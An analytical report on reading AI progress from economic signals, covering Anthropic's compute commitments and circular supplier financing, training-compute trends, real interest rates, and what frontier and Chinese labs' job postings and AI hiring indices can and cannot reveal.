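By October Anthropic had signed larger or additional contracts, including a deal with Musk's company worth up to $120.5 billion. Because the filing left Anthropic's own total blank, Tom's Hardware added together minimums, maximums and estimates. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) rightly warns against treating a similar $807 billion estimate by MarketWatch as a measure of fixed liabilities.

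Anthropic supplied the missing figure a week later. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reports a total of $895.4 billion, which excludes another $150–175 billion of possible payments under deals without fixed sums. The "about $800 billion" in the press counts a partly different set of deals, because it includes the Google chips planned for 2028–2031 and the AMD deal, both of which Anthropic leaves out. Without them, the sum by Tom's Hardware falls to $637 billion, so over $250 billion of Anthropic's total comes from contracts that the October filing didn't price, or from later increases.

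Anthropic's own total is the right measure of how much it has promised to pay, but not all of it is firm. According to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), $213.8 billion is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, sites and regulatory approval. The other $682 billion or so is harder to escape.

Of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in compute commitments, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and a total of $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic spent at a rate of roughly $39 billion a year in the third quarter, so the existing contracts alone imply an 80 percent increase over the following year. They then average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030 and about $30 billion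 a year from 2031 to 2045. The average drops after 2030 because Anthropic hasn't signed most of its contracts for the 2030s yet, so the drop isn't evidence that Anthropic expects to need less computing.

Companies also sign contracts in bursts. Anthropic's purchase commitments rose nearly sixfold in nine months, from $55 billion to $314 billion, but some of them last ten years, so its computing capacity will not grow as fast.

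### When a supplier funds its customer

Many of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors. In circular financing, an investor funds a company that then spends the money on the investor's products, so one decision can look like two separate ones, an investment and a purchase.

Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in a laboratory under an agreement that requires the laboratory to spend it all on the company's chips. If the chips cost $4 billion to make, the company has in effect exchanged $4 billion of chips for shares priced at $10 billion. Newspapers report $10 billion of investment in AI and $10 billion of demand for chips, but both figures come from one agreement, so they aren't separate judgements by an investor and a customer. If each transaction were three times as likely when the laboratory's method works as when it doesn't, two independent transactions would together be nine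 times as likely. Because the agreement requires both, the pair is only three times as likely.

Some of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia promised to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing on Microsoft's Azure cloud, some of it running on Nvidia's chips. In July 2026, AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion alongside a plan for Anthropic to use its chips. The Next Web's *AMD raises $4.75bn in its biggest ever bond sale* describes suppliers funding their own customers as normal in the AI trade. When Anthropic went public, AMD, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, Alphabet and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought $26 billion of shares in a separate placement, almost a quarter of all the money invested at the time.

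Amazon's relationship with Anthropic is older and larger. Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023, has an option to invest $20 billion more, and has agreed to lend or otherwise provide up to $15 billion as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036 and pay the difference if it uses less. Google also owns a stake in Anthropic and has a contract with it worth at least $121.3 billion.

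A rise in Anthropic's valuation can then make the same backers look more successful. In the third quarter of 2025, after a funding round nearly tripled the valuation to $183 billion, Amazon reported a $9.5 billion pre-tax gain on its stake, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. The gain came from revaluing the stake and brought in no cash. Someone who treated the round, the cloud contract and Amazon's higher profit as three signs of confidence would be counting much of the same evidence more than once.

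Defenders of these deals reply that a backer still bears risk. Amazon's investments, option and financing add up to $48 billion, less than half of what Anthropic owes it, so at least $62 billion has to come from customers or other investors. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) points out that a cloud company also has to build or buy the capacity before its customer pays for it. If Anthropic fails, the supplier loses both its shares and its largest customer, so it has good reason to examine the deal carefully before signing.

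Broadcom has put even more at risk, up to about $43 billion. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), citing Fortune, reports that banks and the investment firm Blackstone financed a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the gap between 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for. If $50 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $16.25 billion. Under a separate agreement from March, Anthropic may pay some of its lease bills by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes that can convert into shares, so Broadcom may for a time receive debt instead of cash.

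Such a deal is evidence, as the reply says, but the supplier is mainly betting on demand for computing. Microsoft profits from Anthropic's contract whether Anthropic or OpenAI builds the better model, and Google profits while developing its own models. Their commitments are therefore fair evidence that a great deal of computing will be available, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic has chosen the right research. The suppliers also have little say in that research. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of the company's non-voting shares as mainly strategic business partners.

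### From a contract to an experiment

Money affects the pace of progress only once researchers can use what it buys. Companies first have to make the chips, put up a building, connect it to enough electricity, and install and test the machines. Anthropic says it books most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and its recent contracts fit that figure reasonably well.

| Computing | Agreement | When it becomes available |
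|---|---|---|
| Up to one million of Google's AI chips | October 2025 | More than a gigawatt by the end of 2026 |
| Microsoft's Azure cloud | November 2025 | Minimum spending starts in November 2026 |
| Nvidia chips owned by SpaceX | May to October 2026 | Full capacity in December 2026 |
| AMD chips | July 2026 | First capacity in 2027 |
| Further chips from Google and others | By October 2026 | 2028 to 2031 |

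The first line comes from Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google* and most of the others from Tom's Hardware. SpaceX could deliver quickly because it already owned the chips. New sites take longer and can fall through. For example, either Anthropic or the cloud company Lambda can end $34.9 billion of their contract if Lambda doesn't secure a lease on the building in time. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus also lists permits, lawsuits, grid connections and chip shortages among the possible causes of delay.

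Once the machines work, researchers still have to run experiments, train a model and test it before release. If that takes another six to twelve months, a contract signed today affects released models after about eighteen to thirty months. Most capital expenditure in 2026 therefore can't have contributed to models released that year, and a forecaster who compares the two is mostly looking at the effects of older spending.

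### More compute without a bigger training run

Forecasters long tracked AI progress by the compute used in the largest training run, which worked well for several years because each generation of models used far more than the last. In *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably broken this pattern. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was more capable than GPT-4.5, released that February, but probably took less total compute to train.

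Epoch's explanation depends on the two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, developers improve it further, for example by rewarding it for solving problems correctly. OpenAI had found that extra compute in post-training brought large gains, and it could apply that compute sooner and more cheaply to a smaller model than to one the size of GPT-4.5. Epoch expected this to be temporary, because post-training would eventually grow so large that further gains would again require bigger runs. The earlier "probably" is needed because OpenAI doesn't publish the compute figures.

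A forecaster watching only the largest training run would have been wrong about GPT-5. The laboratory's overall budget would have been a better guide, and Epoch's estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing explains why. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 Compute Went to Experiments* (2025), Epoch put the total at about $7 billion, with roughly $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to running models for users. Most of the $5 billion paid for experiments, failed or preliminary runs, and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models.

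Epoch based these numbers on press reports and its own estimates of training compute, so they are approximate. But the final runs would have to be several times more expensive than Epoch estimates to make up most of the research budget. So a laboratory can double its research computing without training a larger model, and it can train a cheaper model after spending heavily to find the right method. A competitor that already knows the method may need to pay only for the training run.

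### Capital expenditure and the Capabilities Index

After companies reported their first-quarter results, the Financial Times put the planned 2026 capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, 77 percent more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has risen much more steadily. Its highest score went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch put the average since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

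The zero point of Epoch's index is arbitrary, so differences between scores are meaningful but ratios aren't. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that companies spent 77 percent more for an 11 percent improvement. If Epoch added 100 to every score, the two models would have 250 and 267, and the improvement would shrink to 7 percent although neither model had changed.

Dividing points by dollars is no better. If spending grew by 77 percent every year and the index rose by 16 points every year, points per dollar would fall by 44 percent a year indefinitely. A reader could mistake that for collapsing returns, but it follows from dividing a straight line by an exponential curve. If each doubling of inputs added about the same number of points, one would expect the index to rise steadily.

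The two series also measure different things at different times. Capital expenditure pays for buildings that will last decades, chips that serve customers, and cloud computing unrelated to frontier research. Better algorithms raise the index but do not appear in capital expenditure. A sensible comparison would set the index against the logarithm of research compute a year or two earlier, though outsiders have only estimates of that compute. They can fairly conclude that the index has kept rising at a similar rate while spending has grown very quickly, but this does not show what would happen if spending grew slowly.

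### If the growth of inputs slows

In *The Case for AGI by 2030* (2025), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that AI had improved so quickly because computing and the research workforce had both been growing at rates that couldn't last. He expected limits on money, electricity, chips or skilled people to slow that growth between about 2028 and 2032. By then, either AI would be good enough to speed up AI research, or progress would slow considerably. A forecaster who accepts this argument should place an unusually high share of the probability of a major advance on the next few years.

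If the four companies' capital expenditure kept growing by 77 percent a year, it would reach about $7.1 trillion in 2030. That is 6 percent of the world's output in 2025, which Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts at $118 trillion. Even rich companies already need outside money. DW reports that Alphabet announced plans to raise $80 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway.

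In the simple production function with $\beta$ at 0.5, output would grow by 73 percent a year if effort tripled each year, but by only 14 percent if effort grew by 30 percent a year. Spending could therefore still reach a new high every year after progress had slowed sharply.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, reached a similar conclusion from the falling returns to particular kinds of compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he examined charts that OpenAI published for its early reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Developers can improve such a model by letting it think for longer or by training it with more reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Ord estimated that matching the improvement from 100 times as much thinking would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

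Developers could at first afford to increase reinforcement learning tenfold because it made up a tiny part of the cost of training. Once it costs as much as pre-training, each further tenfold increase is very expensive. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". His estimate rests on a few published charts for one family of models, and developers may since have found more efficient ways to train.

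The most common reply is that better algorithms could make up for slower growth in hardware. *GATE* estimates that they at least double effective compute every year. But researchers find many of these improvements by running experiments, so a shortage of compute would probably slow algorithmic progress too. How much is uncertain, and may well be the crux of the disagreement. If most improvements come from ideas that researchers can test with little compute, progress could continue for years on a flat budget. Epoch's estimate that experiments took most of OpenAI's research computing suggests that testing ideas takes a lot of compute, at least at the frontier.

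Others expect the slowdown later than Todd does. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch examined electricity, chip manufacturing, data and the time signals take to travel between chips. It concluded that by 2030 a developer could probably do a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, if someone was willing to pay for it. Companies might be willing if revenue is high enough, since a product that earns hundreds of billions of dollars can justify spending that no venture fund would finance. AI systems that do research themselves might also make up for slower growth in the number of human researchers, although they would also need computing power.

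Forecasters can use the delay between contract and capacity to test the argument. If companies signed far fewer new contracts in 2027, computing capacity would keep growing for another year or more as earlier orders arrived. If Todd and Ord are right, progress would then slow from about 2028 or 2029. If capability kept rising at the old rate well after research compute had levelled off, that would be strong evidence that algorithms or automation could sustain progress without further growth in spending. While research compute is still growing, fast progress is consistent with either view.

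### What interest rates might reveal

Corporate spending shows what a few companies expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), and later in a longer paper, that real interest rates reveal what financial markets as a whole expect. A real interest rate is the rate after subtracting inflation. Their argument uses a standard relationship in economics, which in simplified form is

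$$r \approx \rho + \gamma g + \delta$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is how impatient people are, $g$ is how fast they expect their consumption to grow, $\gamma$ is how strongly they prefer to spread consumption evenly over time, and $\delta$ is the yearly chance that everyone dies.

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. People who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save. With $\rho$ at 1 percent, $\gamma$ at 1 and growth at 2 percent, the real interest rate is 3 percent. It rises to 11 percent if people expect either 10 percent growth or 2 percent growth with an 8 percent yearly risk of extinction. Even a one-in-five chance of 10 percent growth would raise the rate to roughly 4.6 percent.

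Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared countries and found that long-term real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. Because rates were low in early 2023, they concluded that markets didn't expect AI to transform the economy, or destroy humanity, within about thirty years. Unlike a funding round, long-term rates can't be the result of one investor's enthusiasm, and they reflect the chance of disaster as well as of success. They don't indicate which AI method will succeed, since they would be the same whichever did.

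The main objection is that low rates may only show that bond traders haven't thought much about AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish answer that anyone who knows better could make a lot of money by betting that rates will rise, and that such bets would push rates up. But a trader who is right about AI in 2035 may run out of money by 2030, and one who expects extinction can use the profits only if they arrive before it. Their answer is therefore strongest for advances that traders should see coming within a few years.

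Rates also move for many other reasons. Long-term real rates in the United States rose by roughly a percentage point between early 2023 and 2025, which could reflect hopes for AI but also heavy government borrowing or central banks holding fewer bonds. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by studying US bond yields around the releases of major models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple model, this means investors lowered their expectations of growth or saw less chance of an extreme outcome, which would be surprising after the release of impressive models. Alternatively, the releases may have made people more worried about their own jobs and so more eager to save. If so, news of faster AI progress can push interest rates down, and a low rate is not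 good evidence that markets expect little from AI.

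## Job postings and hiring indices

Job postings sometimes show what a company wants its staff to work on, which is rarely clear from a funding round that shows how much the company can spend. A company that needs camera engineers, for example, usually has to advertise for them and describe the work well enough to attract the right people. Anyone can read these postings on the companies' websites. Hiring indices compare the growth of AI hiring with the growth of all hiring. They cover whole countries but leave out nearly all of the detail in the postings.

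### From a posting to a plan

To infer a company's plans, an analyst copies all its job postings on one day, sorts them by function (research, sales, chip design and so on) and counts each group. She repeats this months later and asks what plan would explain the changes.

Sites that copy job postings can get the count wrong. OpenAI's own careers page listed 750 jobs in August 2026. ResuMinder's *Careers at OpenAI* showed 1,606 as active, including one that was 217 days old, while gentic.news' *AI Jobs Report 2026* (2026) counted 64 in May. The counts come from different dates, but hiring probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. The company's own page is the safest source, although one of the 750 jobs listed there seems to have been a recruitment open house in Savannah.

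Sorting job postings takes judgement. OpenAI listed jobs selling its products or helping customers use them under at least six team labels, including "Sales", "Go To Market", "Technical Success" and "OpenAI for Gov". It listed an Applied AI Engineer in London under "Go To Market" and one in Sydney under "Technical Success". A third, under "Codex - Engineering", would work on OpenAI's coding tool itself. These three postings would form one group if sorted by job title and three if sorted by team label.

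A careers page shows vacancies at a single moment, so jobs that take longer to fill make up more of the list. Suppose a company hires ten salespeople and ten researchers every month, and a sales job stays open for one month and a research job for four. On any given day the page lists ten sales jobs and forty research jobs. If the company recruits its researchers privately, the page may list no research jobs.

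### Epoch's study of March 2026

Denain and Hutcheson (2026) applied this method for Epoch AI in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, using postings they collected in early March from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Their main finding is about "go-to-market" roles, meaning sales and related work.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
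| Go-to-market, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Go-to-market, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Helping customers adopt AI (part of go-to-market), a year earlier | 5% | 11% |
| Helping customers adopt AI, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Go-to-market had become the largest category of job postings at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Engineers who help customers use AI accounted for 6 of the 14 percentage points of growth at Anthropic and 6 of the 10 at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson inferred that customers were struggling to make full use of the products. DeepMind's postings contained little information about sales, because Google's existing sales staff sell its models.

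Denain and Hutcheson found postings most informative about new products. OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device. One was for an engineer to build camera software for a battery-powered portable product, another was for a researcher to run AI models on the device itself, and a third mentioned custom chips. Two jobs in Singapore suggested that OpenAI was preparing to manufacture the device. OpenAI also had seven robotics openings, mostly for training robots in simulation. DeepMind had two openings for smart glasses and nine for robotics, from which they inferred that it was working on a humanoid robot with dexterous hands.

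The postings also showed how the companies obtained computing power and data. OpenAI had 21 openings for designing its own chips, or 3 percent of its list. Anthropic had none, but it wanted engineers to oversee data centres that outside firms would design and build, and three lawyers to negotiate the contracts. Both companies were hiring people to build or improve simulated settings where models practise tasks. xAI had 27 openings for work on human-produced training data, work that its competitors mostly contract out or recruit for less visibly.

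Denain and Hutcheson caution that one advertisement for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none. If 21 jobs were 3 percent of OpenAI's list, the list had about 700 jobs. Value The Markets' *OpenAI and Anthropic Shift Focus to Sales by Hiring Salesforce Talent* reports that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026. StartupTalky's *OpenAI's 8,000 Hiring Plan in 2026* (2026) puts this growth at 12 hires a day. At that pace OpenAI would hire 700 people in about two months, so a yearly count of its openings would miss many jobs advertised and filled between counts.

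### How the inferences held up

By December 2026 outsiders could check several of these inferences. The expansion of sales was real, but it is harder to confirm that customers were struggling. A company would post the same jobs if customers were signing up quickly and each needed help getting started. Anthropic's later shortage of computing power for its customers fits this explanation at least as well.

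Anthropic's prospectus showed that its spending on computing for research and internal use was growing much faster than its spending on computing for paying customers, so it would also have been a mistake to conclude from the 12 percent that the company was turning away from research. A laboratory can expand research without posting jobs by giving its existing researchers more chips or having AI agents do some of the work.

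OpenAI's chip postings were an accurate but late indicator. OpenAI (2026) unveiled its first chip, Jalapeño, in June and planned to start using it by the end of the year. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, date the start of design work to mid-2024, more than a year and a half before Epoch's count. OpenAI says only nine months passed between the initial design and the handover to the factory. Since sample chips were already running in June, the design was probably finished or nearly finished by March under either account. Some of the 21 openings may have been for the second version, which Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported was well into development in August. Axios also notes that OpenAI didn't design Jalapeño for training new models, so the company still depends heavily on Nvidia and other suppliers.

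Anthropic's lack of chip postings was a poor guide to its plans. Reuters reported in April that the company was considering its own chips, about four months before a job listing revealed the plan. Anthropic confirmed in August that it was building a team, according to NDTV's *Anthropic To Build In-House Chip Design Team For Claude, Hire Engineers*. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Confirms It Is Building An In-House Chip Team For Claude* (2026) describes the listing, which appeared at about the same time and offered $320,000 to $485,000 a year to engineers who had personally helped bring chips to production. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026) reports that a senior chip engineer from Google joined Anthropic's compute team later that month.

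The likelihood ratio explains why the two chip inferences turned out so differently. Companies that don't intend to design chips almost never advertise for chip designers, so a posting is very strong evidence that a company does. Suppose that 60 percent of companies considering a chip have not yet advertised, and that no company without such plans has. Finding no postings is then only 1.7 times as likely for a company that isn't considering a chip as for one that is, so it is weak evidence that a company has no plans.

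Epoch's reading of Anthropic's data-centre job postings was largely right, as the prospectus confirmed that Anthropic gets nearly all its computing from partners. But the postings, for a handful of engineers and three lawyers, gave no indication that its contracts would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Postings can show how a company plans to get its computing, but they are almost useless for estimating how much it will get.

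The device postings added little to what reporters had already found out. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) described the product in February and said it would launch in February 2027 at the earliest. In July, *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of a speaker with a camera, a battery and moving parts. The camera and battery match the postings.

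An OpenAI executive said in January that the company would unveil the device in the second half of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In late November, Sen's *Why Sam Altman Needs Jony Ive to Build a Physical AI Device* still described it as in development, so outsiders can't yet check whether it runs AI models on its own chip. Sen also mentions a report that OpenAI was moving production to the manufacturer Foxconn to speed up the launch, which supports the inference from the Singapore jobs.

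Fifteen openings were also a poor measure of the project's size. OpenAI had bought the hardware company of Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, in May 2025, and it brought in people without advertising each job. The technology site tbreak reports that OpenAI hired more than 400 former Apple employees. Even if that figure is too high, a count of openings includes only the jobs still vacant after such hiring.

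OpenAI's August job list had four openings for engineers to design or test actuators, the motors that move a robot's joints. The company was evidently still pursuing robots and was now building hardware as well as simulations, though the openings are not evidence that the robots work.

Gaps in job postings could also close quickly. In March, Denain and Hutcheson found no sales jobs at OpenAI or Anthropic in Latin America or the Middle East. By August, OpenAI was advertising for sales and customer engineering staff in São Paulo and a customer engineer in Abu Dhabi.

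### Why analysts get different shares

Around New Year 2026, *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* used an AI tool to sort the postings of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Go-to-market roles made up roughly 40 percent of postings at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch's March figure was about a quarter lower, which would suggest a decline over two months, but Epoch found that the share had risen sharply over the year.

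Different definitions are a more likely explanation. The earlier count includes sales, marketing, partnerships, solutions architects and forward-deployed engineers, who work inside customers' companies. Epoch also includes the last two but doesn't publish a full list of its categories. On a list of 700 jobs, the gap between 28 and 40 percent is 84 jobs, and marketing and partnerships might account for most of them. *What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026), an anonymous count from May, is close to Epoch's count, with 29 percent for OpenAI and, by its figures, about 30 percent for Anthropic.

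The differences are even larger for hardware. *Three AI Labs* found hardware and chip openings only at DeepMind, yet it predicted a consumer device from OpenAI because OpenAI had openings for camera and connectivity engineers. It had evidently put OpenAI's hardware jobs in another category. Epoch then counted 21 chip openings in March, and the anonymous count found 60 for "Hardware/Silicon" in May. Adding Epoch's device and robotics openings to its chip openings gives 43, so the rest must come from new jobs or a broader category. A forecaster can safely compare shares over time only when one analyst has used the same categories throughout.

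The two independent analysts also explained similar jobs differently. *Three AI Labs* attributed Anthropic's many safety openings mainly to its research priorities and to a strategy of selling safety as part of the product. The anonymous analyst combined safety with legal and compliance work, counted 91 openings, and attributed them to the demands of selling to large companies and governments. The number of openings can't show which motive matters more.

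*Three AI Labs* found only seven research openings at OpenAI and offered three explanations: the teams were full, OpenAI was recruiting privately, or it had finished the research phase and was concentrating on products. The author leaned towards the last. In August OpenAI had eight openings whose titles began with "Agent Post-Training", for people to improve how its models carry out long tasks. Whether these count as research or product work again depends on the analyst, but they suggest that OpenAI is still developing its models.

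### A falling share of a growing list

Suppose a laboratory lists 100 jobs, 20 of them in research, and a year later lists 400, 40 of them in research. The number of research jobs has doubled, but their share has fallen from 20 to 10 percent because there are 4.5 times as many other jobs. Someone who saw only the share would think the laboratory was retreating from research.

In Epoch's figures, jobs outside go-to-market fell from 83 to 69 percent of Anthropic's openings. The number of these jobs fell only if total openings grew by less than 20 percent, since 83 divided by 69 is 1.20. At OpenAI the threshold is 14 percent. Epoch's article doesn't give the previous year's totals, but both companies were expanding fast, so the number of these openings probably grew even though their share fell.

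The share of a company's job postings that are for researchers is fair evidence of its priorities, since managers have limited time and money for recruiting. The number of research postings is a better guide to the pace of research, because 40 new researchers can run more experiments than 20, however many salespeople join at the same time. It is still only a rough guide, since it leaves out existing staff.

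### Chinese laboratories' postings

*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) extended the method to DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. Postings are especially useful to foreign observers, who otherwise rely mostly on technical papers and news reports.

They first asked which chips these companies use, because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. ByteDance advertised for an engineer to speed up its models with software made for Nvidia's chips, which is strong evidence that it still runs models on those chips. In another posting, it preferred candidates who knew the Chinese chips Ascend and Cambricon. Z.ai told applicants that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Chinese chips. That model has 16 billion parameters and is probably 10 to 100 times smaller than the company's largest.

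None of this shows how much work each kind of chip does. Wu and colleagues' best guess is that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. The postings support the claim about running models better than the claim about pre-training, because a company might not mention its most sensitive training work in public.

The postings also suggest that start-ups are beginning to build data centres as well as rent computing power. MiniMax wanted staff to help build its own, DeepSeek advertised a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia, and Moonshot was looking for someone to coordinate rented and self-built computing. Wu and colleagues found no mention of start-ups renting computing power abroad, which is one way around the export controls. This is only weak evidence that they aren't doing so, since a company has good reason to leave it out of an advertisement.

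For research and products, they recorded whether each company had at least one posting in an area.

| Area | Companies with a posting |
|---|---|
| Coding | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance, Alibaba |
| AI for science | MiniMax, Z.ai, ByteDance, Alibaba |
| Robotics | Z.ai, ByteDance, Alibaba |
| Wearable devices and other hardware | ByteDance, Alibaba |
| Cars | Alibaba |

The big platform companies were recruiting for more kinds of work than the start-ups. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the platforms' existing supply chains and greater freedom to make expensive bets. The number of openings may also contribute, because a company with many is more likely to have at least one in any given area, and DeepSeek had only 47 in all. The comparison also treats a company as active in an area whether it has one posting there or fifty. Z.ai counts as active in robotics because of two jobs in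 a new exploratory unit, which are evidence of interest but hardly of a change in direction.

Wu and colleagues could use company accounts to check what job postings suggested about how Z.ai and MiniMax make money. Most of Z.ai's go-to-market openings were for selling to businesses, while MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted marketing staff. In 2025 Z.ai earned 73.7 percent of its revenue by running models on its customers' own machines, whereas MiniMax earned about 70 percent from consumer products. MiniMax also advertised jobs in many foreign cities and earned 73 percent of its revenue abroad, compared with 9.8 percent for Z.ai. The postings were therefore consistent with the accounts, although the accounts alone would have shown how the two companies make money.

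The most striking difference from the United States was in required experience, which averaged 5.5 years at American laboratories and only 1.6 at Chinese ones. The Chinese average is low partly because Wu and colleagues counted campus postings as requiring no experience. Their notes are inconsistent about whether they did the same with ordinary postings that gave no figure. When they kept only postings with an explicit number, the Chinese average rose to 3.4 years, closing nearly half of the gap.

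Some of the remaining gap may reflect institutional differences. The Chinese government urges universities to make campus recruitment the main route into work for their graduates, while American companies may face legal trouble if they reject applicants for having too much experience. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company hires for ability instead of experience. Postings also state only the minimum experience required, and the people a company hires may have far more. It is therefore risky to infer from these averages that Chinese research teams are less skilled or will progress more slowly.

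### Relative indices and withheld counts

The reader of a careers page can at least recount the jobs. With a relative index, the publisher often withholds the two numbers behind the ratio. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, examined what anyone can learn from such an index. Their main case is the AI hiring index of OECD.AI, the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which uses data from LinkedIn. In symbols:

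$$R = \Delta \log A - \Delta \log B$$

Here $A$ is the number of hires with AI skills, $B$ is the total number of hires, and $\Delta \log$ is the change in the logarithm, which is close to the growth rate for small changes. An index above zero means AI hiring grew faster than all hiring, or shrank more slowly.

Suppose three countries each had 1,000 AI hires out of 100,000 last year.

| | AI hires this year | All hires this year | $R$ |
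|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 1,100 | 100,000 | 0.095 |
| Second country | 1,000 | 90,909 | 0.095 |
| Third country | 900 | 81,818 | 0.095 |

AI hiring grew in the first country, stood still in the second and fell in the third, yet all three have the same index. A ratio is useful because it cancels out the effect of a large rise in LinkedIn membership in a country, which would increase both counts even if employers had changed nothing. But it also removes the information a forecaster needs to tell a boom in AI hiring from a slump in other hiring.

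Bertamini and colleagues demonstrated the problem using records released by Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two AI models. They studied 106,134 comparisons among 55 models between June and August 2024. The share that involved Anthropic's Claude models fell from 34.6 to 16.4 percent because the site showed Claude less often, though the drop could be mistaken for a collapse in Claude's standing. Fourteen new models had joined and accounted for 57 percent of the later comparisons, while the daily total stayed flat. With the mix of Claude models held fixed, Claude's win rate against the 21 opponents present throughout changed by only 0.01 percentage points, with a margin of about 4 points either way.

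### Why more data can't replace the missing counts

Researchers often want to know whether AI hiring causes something else. Bertamini and colleagues asked whether it reduces employment, but their algebra applies to any outcome, including scores on AI tests. They split the growth of AI hiring into a part that follows total hiring and a remainder $u$:

$$\Delta \log A = \gamma\, \Delta \log B + u$$

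The number $\gamma$ measures how strongly AI hiring responds when total hiring changes. A regression of employment growth $g$ on the index then gives the coefficient

$$\beta = \frac{(\gamma - 1)\,\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta \log B, g) + \delta\,\mathrm{Var}(u) + \mathrm{Cov}(u, \eta)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

where $\delta$ is the effect the researcher is looking for and $\eta$ is everything else that moves employment. The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}$, measures whether two things move together, and the variance, $\mathrm{Var}$, how much one thing varies.

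The first term can produce a false result on its own. If $\gamma$ is 0.6 and total hiring grows by 10 percent in a good year, AI hiring grows by about 6 percent and the index falls by about 4 points. Employment rises in the same year, so a lower index coincides with more jobs even if AI hiring has no effect on employment. The third term covers events that directly affect both the index and employment, such as a rise in interest rates that makes companies cut AI hiring and other jobs at once.

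With one equation and three unknowns, any value of $\beta$ is compatible with any value of $\delta$. Adding more years doesn't help. Comparing each country only with its own average doesn't help either, because that changes all three terms together. To isolate the effect, a researcher would have to assume both that AI hiring follows total hiring exactly and that no outside event affects both AI hiring and employment. Otherwise, she would need something that changes AI hiring without affecting total hiring or employment in any other way. Bertamini and colleagues found nothing like this in the published data.

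If OECD.AI also published total hiring, anyone could calculate $\gamma$ and remove the first term. The third term would remain, and the estimate might get worse. Suppose the true effect is zero, the first term contributes −0.3 and the third contributes +0.2. The index alone gives −0.1. Removing the first term changes the estimate to +0.2 (ignoring a small change of scale), which is further from the truth. Disclosure would still be worthwhile because researchers could see whether AI hiring had risen or total hiring had fallen. Bertamini and colleagues recommend publishing the actual counts, since LinkedIn's published rates also leave out how fast its membership is growing.

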